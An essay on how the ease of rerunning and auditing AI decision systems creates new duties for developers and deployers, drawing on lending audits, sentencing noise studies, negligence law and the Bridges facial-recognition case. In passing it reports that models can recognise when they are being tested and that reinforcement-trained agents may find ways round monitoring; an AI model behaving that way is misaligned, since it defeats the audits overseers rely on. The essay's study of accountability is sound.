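# How the Measurability of Machine Behaviour Creates Duties That Did Not Exist for Humans

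## What can be measured in a machine but not in a person

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for decisions that people used to make alone, such as who gets a loan, how a bank settles a complaint, and which job applicant gets an interview. The moral and legal rules for these decisions developed around human decision-makers, who are hard to examine. Nobody can erase a judge's memory of a case and have the judge sentence the same defendant again to see whether the sentence changes. An investigator can run a similar test on an AI system thousands of times, before anyone uses the system on a real case. Because such tests are possible, the *developer* (the organisation that builds a system) and the *deployer* (the one that puts it to use on real people or tasks) may have a duty to find out things about the system that nobody expects an employer to find out about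 an employee. They may also have a duty to hold the system to a stricter standard than a person.

Suppose a loan officer refuses a shop owner a small-business loan and writes "insufficient cash flow" in the file. She suspects that her age counted against her, and she complains. An investigator can interview the officer, read the file and compare it with others from the same desk. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, explain why this so often fails. People accused of discrimination may lie, and honest people may not know why they chose as they did, since much of choosing is automatic and people supply the reasons afterwards. There are also often too few cases to compare. If a firm has hired ten people into a job in five years, and 20 qualifications might plausibly matter, nobody can tell whether it passed over a similarly qualified candidate.

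Now suppose the bank across the street uses a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply), and the model refuses the same application for the same stated reason. The investigator can resubmit the unchanged file repeatedly and count the refusals. The investigator can then change the applicant's age from 61 to 35, changing nothing else, and count again. The model's written reason deserves no more trust than the officer's, but the investigator can check it by putting better cash-flow figures in the file and seeing whether the model approves the loan.

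### What makes a machine testable

Several properties make this possible, and they don't all hold equally well. The first is that a language model carries nothing from one run to the next unless somebody stores the exchange and feeds it back in, so the second trial starts where the first one did. A loan officer who sees the same file twice may remember it. Some AI systems now keep notes between tasks, so the tester has to restore those notes to their starting state as well as restart the model.

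Copying matters for a different reason. A model is a file of numbers, and anyone who holds the file can run many identical copies side by side. A finding about one copy then applies to every other copy in the same set-up, whereas a finding about one loan officer says little about the officer at the next desk. (The same fact makes a fault more serious, because every copy has it.)

Many models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may approve it on another run. Rerunning the same request shows how often the model approves it. The audit in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) starts with requests that a model approves in between 25 and 75 per cent of runs, then changes one part of the model's input at a time. The effects are easiest to see in these close cases, where a small change can alter the result. An applicant whose request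 falls in this range learns very little from a single refusal about how the system treats her.

Changing one input is easy when it is a separate field, such as age, but harder when it is expressed throughout the text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models each rewrite 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different age, place, education and social standing. Systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money for each of the 72,000 resulting texts. The styles of older, better-educated and better-off writers drew slightly more generous remedies, though no gap in monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different answers about money in 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of pairs. An audit of group averages alone would therefore have found almost nothing,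 even though individual complainants were getting different results because of how they, or the rewriting model, happened to phrase things. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged a material change of fact in 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of them respectively, but the instability persisted in the rewrites that neither model flagged.

The remaining properties are scale, full logging and testing before use. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes a simulated credit audit with 24,000 controlled applications, 6,000 for each configuration of the system. A deployer can record every word that goes into and comes out of a model, while a human officer's file holds only what the officer chose to write down. The deployer can do all of this before the first real application. Banks test trainees too, but with a handful of practice files, and trainees know that it's practice. Models sometimes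 recognise a test as well, a problem researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

### Access, a stored version and enough runs

None of this requires understanding how the model works internally. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that it is mathematically impossible to predict an algorithm's behaviour by reading its code. They write, "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." But an investigator can run it. They argue that even when an algorithm is opaque, investigators can experiment on its outputs and examine how people built it, and that neither is possible with humans.

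The experimental half of that argument applies to language models, but the half about reading the builder's intentions applies only partly. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is a hiring tool made of two algorithms: a "trainer", which learns from past data, and a "screener", which the trainer produces and which scores each new applicant. To build the trainer, somebody had to write down which outcome it should predict, such as sales or length of service, and a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable. A general-purpose language model that a bank has told to assess loans has no such written target for lending. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis.

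Princeton CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a short blog post by the computer scientist Edward Felten, states this claim in its simplest form. A person asked about bias can lie or be unaware of it. An investigator can check that an algorithm never received the applicant's group, or rerun it with that field changed. Felten argues that if outsiders can't do this, somebody has chosen to keep the algorithm or its data secret, which using a computer didn't require. One reader replied that a learning system might use clues scattered across other inputs to lower a group's chances by only one per cent, which would be very hard to detect.

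Repeated runs can reveal small differences in how a model treats two versions of a loan file. If the model approves a file with probability *p*, the share of approvals in *n* independent runs has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a file with an even chance of approval, that is five percentage points after 100 runs and half a point after 10,000. For a one-point difference between the two versions to be two standard errors from zero, the tester needs about 20,000 runs of each. A machine can do this many runs, but no loan officer could. To measure an effect across a whole group, the tester also needs many different files that contain clues to group membership.

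The number of runs needed depends on the model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested whether identical inputs to financial tasks gave identical outputs, using 16 runs per condition and 480 in all. Two small models were perfectly consistent at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A much larger model was only 12.5 per cent consistent, both at that setting and at others. A tester who ran the larger model once on each version of a file could easily have mistaken this variation for discrimination.

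The other conditions depend on people. Someone must keep the exact version that made the decision, along with its settings and any other data it received. Kleinberg and colleagues restrict their argument to systems whose algorithms and training data are "fixed, stored objects". They exclude web search and online advertising, where systems are retrained constantly and past versions may be impossible to reconstruct. They want firms to be required to store the components and open them to examination, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The investigator also needs access. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against a set standard, which depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper distinguishes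 this from explainability, which means making the system's workings understandable to people, so a bank could let an outsider test a model properly even if no one could explain it.

### How far people can be measured

Researchers can measure human decision-makers too, sometimes very well. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used the near-random assignment of applicants to examiners at a British lender and found bias against immigrant and older applicants. The bias was visible in long-run profits but not in the short-run measure the firm used to judge its examiners. Brock and De Haas, in *Discriminatory Lending*, gave 334 Turkish loan officers real applications with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The officers approved men and women at the same rate, but were 30 per cent more likely to demand a guarantor when the applicant appeared to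 be a woman.

A *noise audit* looks for a different fault, noise, which is variation among judgements that ought to agree. It gives several professionals the same cases and measures how much their answers differ. The federal judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran one of the fullest on themselves. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 50 judges up to 30 presentence reports each, five a week for six weeks. Twenty were real reports with the names and places changed, chosen to resemble the courts' usual cases. In the first of these, an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine, with a median of ten years and $50,000. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Almost every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others, so knowing who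 the judge was would not have helped a defendant's lawyer much in predicting the sentence.

The judges were sentencing defendants on paper and may have taken less care than they would in person. Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only a little, because experienced judges differed about as widely on familiar offences. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports similar disagreement at an insurance company, where an audit found a median difference of 55 per cent between the prices its underwriters set for identical policies. When 828 executives were asked how much expert judgements vary, their median guess was 10 per cent.

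The sentencing study also shows the limits of measuring people. The researchers wrote two versions of each of the last ten reports, differing in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or been convicted after trial. Half the judges got each version, so the study compared groups of judges, and no judge sentenced both. Judges who had sentenced the real defendant didn't receive that report, because they already knew too much. The study also excluded, by definition, variation within one judge, from mood or prejudice. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, gave 16 invented cases to 264 federal judges. They too measured disagreement between judges but not a single judge's instability over time, and they noted that their figures therefore probably understate the problem.

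Suppose a real defendant got 15 years in a case like the first one. The audit shows that other judges would have given him five, but it can't show whether his own judge would have given 15 on another morning, or which fact in the report led to the sentence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman says in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that noise can't be identified in a particular judgement, only in sets of them. A case can occasionally be repeated on the same person, and fingerprint analysts have contradicted themselves when shown the same print at different times. With a model, testers can routinely repeat the case and build a whole set of judgements around the one decision in dispute. But even 10,000 runs won't show whether 15 years was the right sentence, because somebody has to supply a standard for that.

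### Three kinds of test and five duties

Testers use these properties in three main ways. A *counterfactual test* runs the same case twice with one detail changed, to see whether the decision changes. *Red-teaming* is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails or does harm, so it shows what can go wrong but little about how often. A *behavioural audit* systematically checks a system's conduct in many staged or real situations against a stated standard. That standard may be a law, a bank's lending policy or a *behaviour document*, a developer's published statement of how its models should act.

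If measurability does create duties, there are at least five candidates, and they fall on different people.

| Duty | What it asks | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| To look (the *duty to inquire*) | Find out whether the system does harm, before or while using it | The developer before release; the deployer for its own applicants and settings |
| To meet a higher bar | Hold the system's conduct to a stricter *standard of care* than a person's | Developer and deployer answer for it; legislators, courts and regulators set it |
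| To repair | Change or withdraw a system after a test exposes a fault | The developer, who can retrain it; the deployer, who can change its instructions or stop using it |
| To keep it testable | Store versions, settings and logs, and give testers access | The developer for the model; the deployer for the record of its use |
| To report | Tell regulators, customers and affected people what the tests found | The developer, for instance in a *system card*, the report published with a model; the deployer, for results in its own use |

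A standard of care is the level of caution used to judge whether conduct is careless. For a machine, one obvious standard is the *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task. The sentencing study suggests that this baseline can be low.

Someone can consistently accept some of these duties and reject others. They might think that a bank must test its loan model for age bias but deny that the model has to do better than the officers it replaced. The bank might test, find a gap and be unable to close it because it rents the model from a developer that won't retrain it. Or it might have discarded the version that refused the shop owner, so it can no longer investigate her refusal. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company develops the model and another relies on it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on real mortgage applications, lists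 among its open questions who is accountable when a lender relies on a third party's model for its reasons.

Every duty in the table falls on an organisation or an official. People also speak of the duties of an AI, as in "the model must not count age against an applicant". Here, such statements describe a standard to which others hold the system's conduct, just as a bridge must carry a certain load. The five duties don't depend on whether an AI system could be a moral agent, one that owes something to the shop owner and deserves blame for failing her.

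## When the ability to find out becomes a duty to find out

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide small-business loans for a year, then discovers that the model refuses older applicants more often than younger ones with the same finances. The manager responsible says that nobody knew. If a loan officer had shown the same pattern, the bank could often have said this honestly, because it would have had no practical way of finding out. There is an argument for rejecting that answer when a model made the decisions, which is as follows.

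1. Someone who does harm out of ignorance has an excuse only if the ignorance was not itself culpable.
2. Ignorance is culpable when the fact mattered morally and the person could have discovered it at a cost that was reasonable given the stakes.
3. It matters morally whether a system that makes decisions about people wrongs some of them.
4. Testing lets a developer or deployer discover many such faults at low cost.
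5. So a developer or deployer that did not test cannot plead ignorance of a fault that reasonable testing would have revealed.

The argument fails without the premise about stakes. The bank could easily measure whether its model uses more semicolons on Tuesdays, but it has no duty to do so. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) compares two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he need only knock, put his head in and shout. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she must check every room, perhaps twice. The house is equally easy to search in both cases, and Jill must search more thoroughly only because of what she is about to do. Guerrero calls a fact that would make an action wrong a "blocker" for that action, and thinks people must generally check for the obvious ones. A hidden penalty for age is a blocker for using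 a model on loan applications, just as a person in the house is a blocker for demolition.

For Guerrero, ignorance is culpable only if the failure to investigate caused it. If the bank skipped a test that would have missed the age penalty anyway, it may have been careless, but that doesn't explain why it didn't know. There are also harms that nobody could reasonably look for. Guerrero imagines a man called Clint whose kitchen light has two switches. One of them also gives two people in New York heart attacks, by a route so obscure that Clint isn't to blame for using it. AI systems can also respond to unexpected features, such as the writing style of a complaint in Priest's audit. Testing weakens Clint's excuse, because a tester can learn that a feature causes harm without knowing how, but only if somebody thinks to test that feature.

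### Knowing that one doesn't know

The first premise, that culpable ignorance is no excuse, leaves open whether blameless ignorance always is one. Guerrero argues that sometimes it isn't. In his example, Douglas wonders whether pigs have a moral status that makes it wrong to kill them for food. He thinks hard, can't decide, and kills one anyway because he likes the taste, although he has plenty of other things to eat. Guerrero blames him for acting on his ignorance, though not for the ignorance itself. Under the principle in Guerrero's title, a person who knows they don't know whether a living organism has significant moral status deserves blame for killing it, unless they believe that something of substantial moral significance compels them to.

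Guerrero says that similar examples work for ignorance of ordinary facts. If so, the bank is in a worse position than the five steps suggest, because it might be wrong to use a model whose effects remained uncertain even after careful testing. But the principle concerns killing, and it's hard to apply to lending, where refusing to lend at all also hurts people. It would apply more strongly to a model that helped decide which patients get intensive care.

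Some organisations may avoid a test because they suspect what it will show. In *You Oughta Know*, Licon (2025) calls this kind of avoidance strategic ignorance. His example is Winston, who throws away leaflets about the ethics of eating meat because he suspects they would persuade him to stop. Licon argues that people like Winston have a duty to acquire the knowledge they are avoiding, provided they can get it and are aware that it would move them to act rightly. A compliance team that cancels an age test because a bad result would oblige it to delay the launch seems to meet both conditions.

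But Licon's conditions don't cover a bank that never thought about age, or one that would use the model whatever the test showed. Culpable ignorance covers both. Licon quotes the philosopher Holly Smith's example of a doctor who blinds a patient by giving too much oxygen because he hasn't read a warning in the latest issue of his medical journal. He should have read it, whether or not it would have changed what he did.

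The doctor only had to read what others had discovered, whereas a model's tester has to produce the evidence. A duty to produce evidence isn't unusual either. Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, describes Bob, whose factory releases large amounts of waste. Bob clearly ought to investigate what the waste does to his neighbours, even if nobody has studied it before. He also can't escape blame by commissioning a study and then seizing on its few inconsistencies because they suit him.

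### When every test is cheap but there are too many

Hartford mainly worries that such duties demand too much. Looking up one fact takes almost no effort, so in any single case it seems fair to say that a person should have known. But nobody could look up every fact that might affect whether their actions are right, and people often don't realise that a choice has moral consequences at all. Hartford concludes that any general duty to know will be either far too demanding overall or too lenient in particular cases.

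Testing a model can raise the same problem. Suppose the bank wants to check 30 details of one loan file, singly and in pairs. That requires 465 altered versions, plus the original. Detecting a one-point difference takes roughly 20,000 runs per version, so at 50 cents per run, testing a single file would cost $4.66 million.

Hartford rejects the view that a person who knows enough about moral matters in general is excused for not knowing the rest. In Hartford's example, Samuel buys vegetables that enslaved workers harvested. If he could easily have found this out, his knowledge of an endangered toad doesn't excuse him. By the same reasoning, running 50 other tests doesn't excuse a bank for failing to test for age.

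The objection is weaker against organisations. Hartford discusses the philosopher Steve Vanderheiden's view that states and other large organisations can process far more information than individuals can, and so have less claim to be excused. She replies that this doesn't relieve individuals of their own duties, since real states often neglect theirs. Her reply does not refute his claim about organisations. Hartford also accepts that professional roles create duties to know, and a bank that sells loans has taken on such a role. It has a limited number of products to examine, and no private life for the work to crowd out. It still needs a way to decide which tests are worth the money.

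### Putting a price on the duty

Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, offers a test for when a precaution becomes a duty. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner is liable for not taking it if B is less than P × L. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, explains that the burden should be compared only with the expected loss the precaution prevents. In his example, a railway has a 50 per cent chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops. Devices that catch sparks would cost $35,000 and cut the chance to 30 per cent, which lowers the expected loss by $40,000, so the railway must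 fit them. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire and lower the expected loss by $100,000, but it would cost $200,000, so the railway needn't do it.

A test prevents harm only if it finds a fault and somebody then fixes it. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a hidden fault, *d* the chance that testing finds the fault and somebody fixes it, and *L* the loss if the fault remains. Testing reduces the expected loss from *p* × *L* to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, a reduction of *p* × *d* × *L*. The organisation should test if that reduction exceeds the cost of testing, *B*.

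In a hypothetical case where *p* is 0.02, *d* is 0.6 and *L* is $5 million, testing is worth $60,000. The table compares 10,000 runs of a model with 10,000 staged encounters with a professional, such as a loan officer meeting actors who pose as applicants.

| | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one trial | $0.50 | $50 |
| Cost of 10,000 trials (*B*) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected benefit (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
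| Does the formula require the test? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a fault at which benefit equals cost | 1 in 600 | 1 in 6 |

The bottom row shows how much suspicion it takes to trigger the duty. A bank must test the model if it thinks there is more than one chance in 600 of a hidden fault. For the professional, the threshold is one in six. Several credible complaints about the same officer might well raise the probability above that, so the formula can still require testing a person, but only on much stronger grounds.

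The example assumes the same loss for the professional and the model, but a fault in a model affects every decision its copies make, so *L* will often be larger for the model. The example also understates the cost of testing the model, because the 50 cents pays only for computing. Someone has to write realistic cases, decide what counts as a fault and read the results, and the launch may have to wait. Pandya counts forgone profit as part of a precaution's cost. If staff time and delay came to $55,000, the model test would only break even.

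The value of *d* needs care as well. Read literally, the formula excuses a bank that has decided never to fix anything, because *d* is then zero and testing achieves nothing. To avoid rewarding stubbornness, *d* has to be the chance that a reasonably careful organisation would find the fault and act on it. Even a bank that can't retrain its model has ways to act on a bad result. (How long it must go on searching for a fairer replacement is a further matter.)

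Nobody knows *p* exactly before testing, and Pandya notes that Hand thought such quantities hard to estimate. The formula also adds up losses in money, so if the bank has only a few older applicants, their total loss may be smaller than the cost of the test, and the bank would not have to test how it treats them. That is a poor result for a duty meant to protect people from discrimination, so the formula is better used to justify testing than to excuse not testing.

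### The tugs without working radios

Fifteen years before he wrote the formula, Hand decided a case about radio, then a cheap new way of finding things out. In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. A gale caught them the next day off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tugs with similar tows had gone into the breakwater on the 8th, and three of their masters testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radios, but neither set worked properly.

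Hand (1932) held the tugs liable in *The Tj Hooper*. A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned of dangers the crew could not otherwise discover. The tug owner could not avoid liability by showing that tug companies generally did not supply radios, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Hand also considered whether a forecast would have made any difference. The *Montrose*'s master said he would certainly have taken shelter, so *d* in the formula was high. The barges were also unfit for the voyage, so their owner shared the loss. A bank that skipped a test and a developer that supplied a faulty model might likewise both be liable for the same refusals.

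Lawyers remember the case for the rule that following the custom of a trade is no defence, but it concerned a precaution that some in the trade already took. Coxe, the trial judge in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, described the use of radios on coastwise tugs as almost universal, after a tug master testified that 90 per cent carried them. On appeal, Hand didn't accept that there was a general custom, since only one company equipped its own tugs and elsewhere the sets belonged to the crews. But he did say that some tugs had radios, and that those without were "too slack". The case is therefore good authority for requiring a test that some careful organisations already run, but weaker authority for requiring one that nobody has tried.

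*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported American decisions on technology and finds that courts almost never treat compliance with an industry standard as conclusive. Hurwitz and Lu expect the same for AI, where organisations are writing standards before there is much experience of accidents. A bank that followed an industry checklist with no age test could use it as evidence of care, but probably couldn't rely on it alone.

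Radios made tugs safer, but they also gave tug owners a new way to be negligent. The legal scholar Mark Grady developed a general theory of this in 1988, which *Technology & Torts* (De Mot and Depoorter, 2010) explains and turns into a formal model. Harm that was bad luck before a safety technology existed can afterwards be the fault of somebody who failed to use it. It matters a great deal whether people must repeat the precaution. Buying a dialysis machine is a single act, but staff then have to connect it correctly and keep checking it. De Mot and Depoorter imagine a nurse who has to check a machine 500 times a year. With moderate practice she remembers 99 per cent of the time, and the extra training needed for a perfect record may cost more than it saves. Yet courts don't excuse lapses of memory, so she is liable if harm follows from any of the five checks she is likely to miss.

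A deployer has to keep testing a model after launch, because a new version, a change to the instructions or a new group of customers can make the old results obsolete. Buying the machine happens once, but a deployer can forget to retest on each of these occasions. Software has an advantage over nurses here, because an organisation can make the test run automatically whenever the model changes. If automatic testing costs little, forgetting to retest will be hard to excuse.

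### The police force that never checked

An English case shows what a duty to inquire can require when nobody has proved that a system does harm. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police tried out software that compared faces in live video with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. An officer usually reviewed any match the software reported. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) gives about 50 deployments and an estimated 500,000 scanned faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on any watchlist, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff, on a city-centre street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018.

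One of Bridges's claims was that the force had broken the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force's equality assessment, written in April 2017, considered direct discrimination, but not the possibility that the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. A lower court rejected the claim in 2019. Nobody had suggested in April 2017 that this software might be biased, and Bridges's expert could speak only about facial recognition in general.

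In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*. It found that the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police had broken their duty by failing to check, regardless of what a check would have found.

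*Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) examines the force's three defences. First, the force said that an officer checked each match, but a later check couldn't replace the duty to gather information beforehand, and the judges remarked that people make mistakes too. Second, its own statistics showed that 82 per cent of alerts for women were false, against 66 per cent for men, and it attributed the difference to two women on the watchlist whose faces matched easily. Third, it reported that 98.5 per cent of false alerts concerned white northern Europeans, and concluded that there was no racial bias.

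That conclusion doesn't follow, because the force had left out the people the cameras scanned without raising an alert. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 9,900 white people and 100 black people walk past, and the software wrongly flags 98 of the white people and two of the black. White people account for 98 per cent of the false alerts, yet a black passer-by is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. A duty to inquire must therefore include a minimum level of competence. The judges also pointed out that the officer who did the analysis was not a technical expert.

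The force's remaining defence was a statement from the manufacturer's witness that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. The company wouldn't release the details, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that the police could not rely on it to discharge a duty they weren't allowed to delegate. Bridges's expert had said that assessing the software for bias required the training data. The force might still have learned a good deal without it, by walking volunteers past its own cameras and comparing the error rates by sex and ethnicity.

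Goudie (2020) points out in *PSED* that the equality duty governs the process and not the outcome, so a force that investigated properly and found some bias would not have breached it on that ground alone. Bridges failed to show that the use of the cameras was out of proportion to its benefits. He won on two grounds besides the equality duty: the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the software and whom to put on the watchlist, and the data protection assessment was deficient. The judges refused to relax the equality duty for a trial, saying that a trial, if anything, made it more important to gather the information. The Law Gazette reported that they found the breach was continuing.

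The courts in *Bridges* disagreed about how much suspicion must exist before the duty applies. The lower court wanted a specific reason to doubt this particular product, while the Court of Appeal was satisfied with evidence that programs of this type can be biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson compare *Ewert v Canada*, in which an Indigenous prisoner challenged psychological tests developed and validated mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada required "some reason" to doubt the tests, and found it in long-standing concerns about cultural bias in such tools. The government could feasibly have researched these concerns and hadn't, so it had broken its duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. In the formula, evidence about similar systems can make *p* large enough for the duty to apply. Maxwell and Tomlinson leave open what courts would do with a new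 type of system for which no such evidence exists.

### An old duty with fewer excuses

Most of this duty is old. The equality duty predates the cameras, and the judges in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* applied settled principles, including that an authority without the relevant material has "a duty to acquire it". The judgment also traces the equality duty's purpose to the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which examined the failed police investigation of a black teenager's murder. Parliament wanted public bodies to look for discrimination in their own practices rather than wait for someone to prove an unlawful act. Maxwell and Tomlinson trace the wider duty of enquiry in public law to a 1977 decision.

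Ignorance can stop being an excuse even though the duty to find out hasn't changed. Hartford gives the example of potatoes from Bethal in apartheid South Africa, which farmers grew using brutal prison labour. Few buyers could easily have known this before a widely publicised boycott in 1959, so she would judge someone who bought the potatoes in ignorance in 1960 quite differently from someone who did so in 1958. The bank that says nobody knew about its model's age penalty is in the position of the 1960 buyer if a test was affordable and the risk was well known. Its specific task, such as running a loan file 20,000 times with the age changed, is new, but it follows from the existing obligation to take reasonable trouble to find out.

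In *Bridges*, the manufacturer's secrecy hindered an inquiry, and the judges left the police to bear the consequences. An authority that wants to comply with the equality duty therefore has reason to choose a system it can test, or to insist on access when it signs the contract. This has no close counterpart for human staff, since nobody expects a bank to hire only loan officers whose memories it can reset. But the equality duty binds public authorities, so a private bank's obligation to choose a testable model rests on the moral argument and on what a court would count as reasonable care.

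## Setting the bar at the human standard or above it

Suppose the bank does test its loan model on practice files for which experienced lenders have agreed the right answer, and the model gets 6 per cent of them wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on what the bank compares it with. The table gives four possible bars, with invented error rates on the same files.

| Bar | Error rate | Does the model pass? |
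|---|---|---|
| The average loan officer | 10% | Yes |
| A competent loan officer | 7% | Yes |
| The best loan officer | 4% | No |
| The best feasible machine | 3% | No |

The argument for holding a system to the standard of the average officer is that customers would suffer no more mistakes overall than they did before it took over the work. But an average includes people who do the job badly. The average driver's crash rate, for example, includes the crashes of drunk and exhausted drivers, and it would be odd to set a lower bar for machines because of conduct that is already illegal.

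Courts usually ask whether a person acted with reasonable competence, which can be a higher standard than average performance. Parliament has adopted a similar standard for self-driving vehicles in Britain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

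Nobody expects every loan officer to match the best one, because most couldn't, and the best one can see only so many applicants. But a developer that builds a model as good as the best officer can copy it to every branch, so scarcity doesn't justify holding the model to a lower standard. The best officer is hard to identify, though, because the top scorer among 50 probably owes some of her score to luck, and someone who judges restaurant loans well may judge farm loans badly.

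The best feasible machine is the best one the bank could have obtained at a reasonable price, and Hand's formula can help decide what is reasonable. If a better model would prevent $60,000 of losses and cost $20,000 more to run, the bank should switch, even if its present model already outperforms its staff. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, who would eventually apply this bar to people too. He thinks that once AI is safer than people and a practical substitute for them, it should set the standard of care for everyone. The drawback is that the bar moves with each new release, so a bank that met it in March could miss it in June without having changed anything.

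### The case for treating people and machines alike

The best-known dispute about asking more of machines than of people concerns explanations rather than error rates. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody asks this of people.

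1. People give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons don't reveal the mental process behind the decision, and people often make them up afterwards.
2. Society accepts such reasons from loan officers, officials and judges.
3. Developers can obtain explanations of a similar kind from machines.
4. How much explanation to demand should depend on the stakes of the decision, whoever or whatever makes it.
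5. So it is a double standard to demand an account of a machine's inner workings as well.

The first step is well supported. Even judges, who must write down their reasons, have wide discretion that appeal courts rarely disturb. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. In their example of the third step, a driver learns from her car insurer's system that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

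That example also shows a weakness in the argument. The insurer can change the night driving to 10 per cent, run the file again and see whether the driver gets the cheapest tier. If a human underwriter told her the same thing, she would have to take his word for it. Zerilli and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody in the explainable AI literature had argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people. Felten, in a blog post, and Kleinberg and colleagues, in an article, argue something very close to that. If they are right, the same principle (explain as much as the stakes require) can produce different demands in practice, because only the algorithm can supply a checked explanation.

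Zerilli and colleagues also concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since otherwise there would be little reason to use it apart from efficiency. So they oppose extra demands for explanation much more firmly than extra demands for performance.

They reject two other reasons for a double standard, with less success. One is that a single algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that a larger impact raises the stakes, and therefore the bar, for any decision-maker. By that principle, though, a model that decides 200,000 loan applications a year must meet a higher bar than an officer who decides 400, so the bank has to do extra work whether or not anyone calls it a double standard.

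The other reason is that nobody can sack, fine or imprison an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answered in 2018 that such penalties exist because people, unlike machines, have motives to behave badly. That is harder to believe now. Reed and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, may lead AI agents to find ways round monitoring and safeguards. If penalties can't deter a system trained like that, its developer needs some other check on it, and testing is an obvious one.

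### Control over the design

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard with two arguments. The first starts from the premise, which they say Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as feasible at a reasonable cost.

Günther and Kasirzadeh use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people after its stability software pushed the nose down. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the software relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. It would not have helped to say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this, as if it were a person with reasons. So for some decisions, people need to know about the design. Engineers can often examine the design of software, whereas nobody can yet trace most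 human decisions to the wiring of a brain. Engineers can also change the design, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what other people do. They conclude that asking more of machines should be the default, though other considerations can override it, such as the value of a powerful but opaque system that could bring a breakthrough.

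The Boeing example works because engineers could read the design and find the fault. The shop owner couldn't learn why a language model refused her from a list of its billions of numbers. But a similar argument applies to testing, since a model is easier to test than an officer and easier to change afterwards. If responsibility follows from control, it falls mainly on the developer, since a bank that rents a model controls only its instructions and its use. Responsibility can also vary with the degree of control. Banks can't rewire their officers, but they do write the lending rules, run the training and set the bonuses.

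Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is about what they call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values, partly by computing a quantity such as *x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³. No ordinary reason corresponds to that quantity. Other software might translate it into something readable, but nobody could check that the translation was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that since people can't get reasons from such a system, people have to rely on its design instead.

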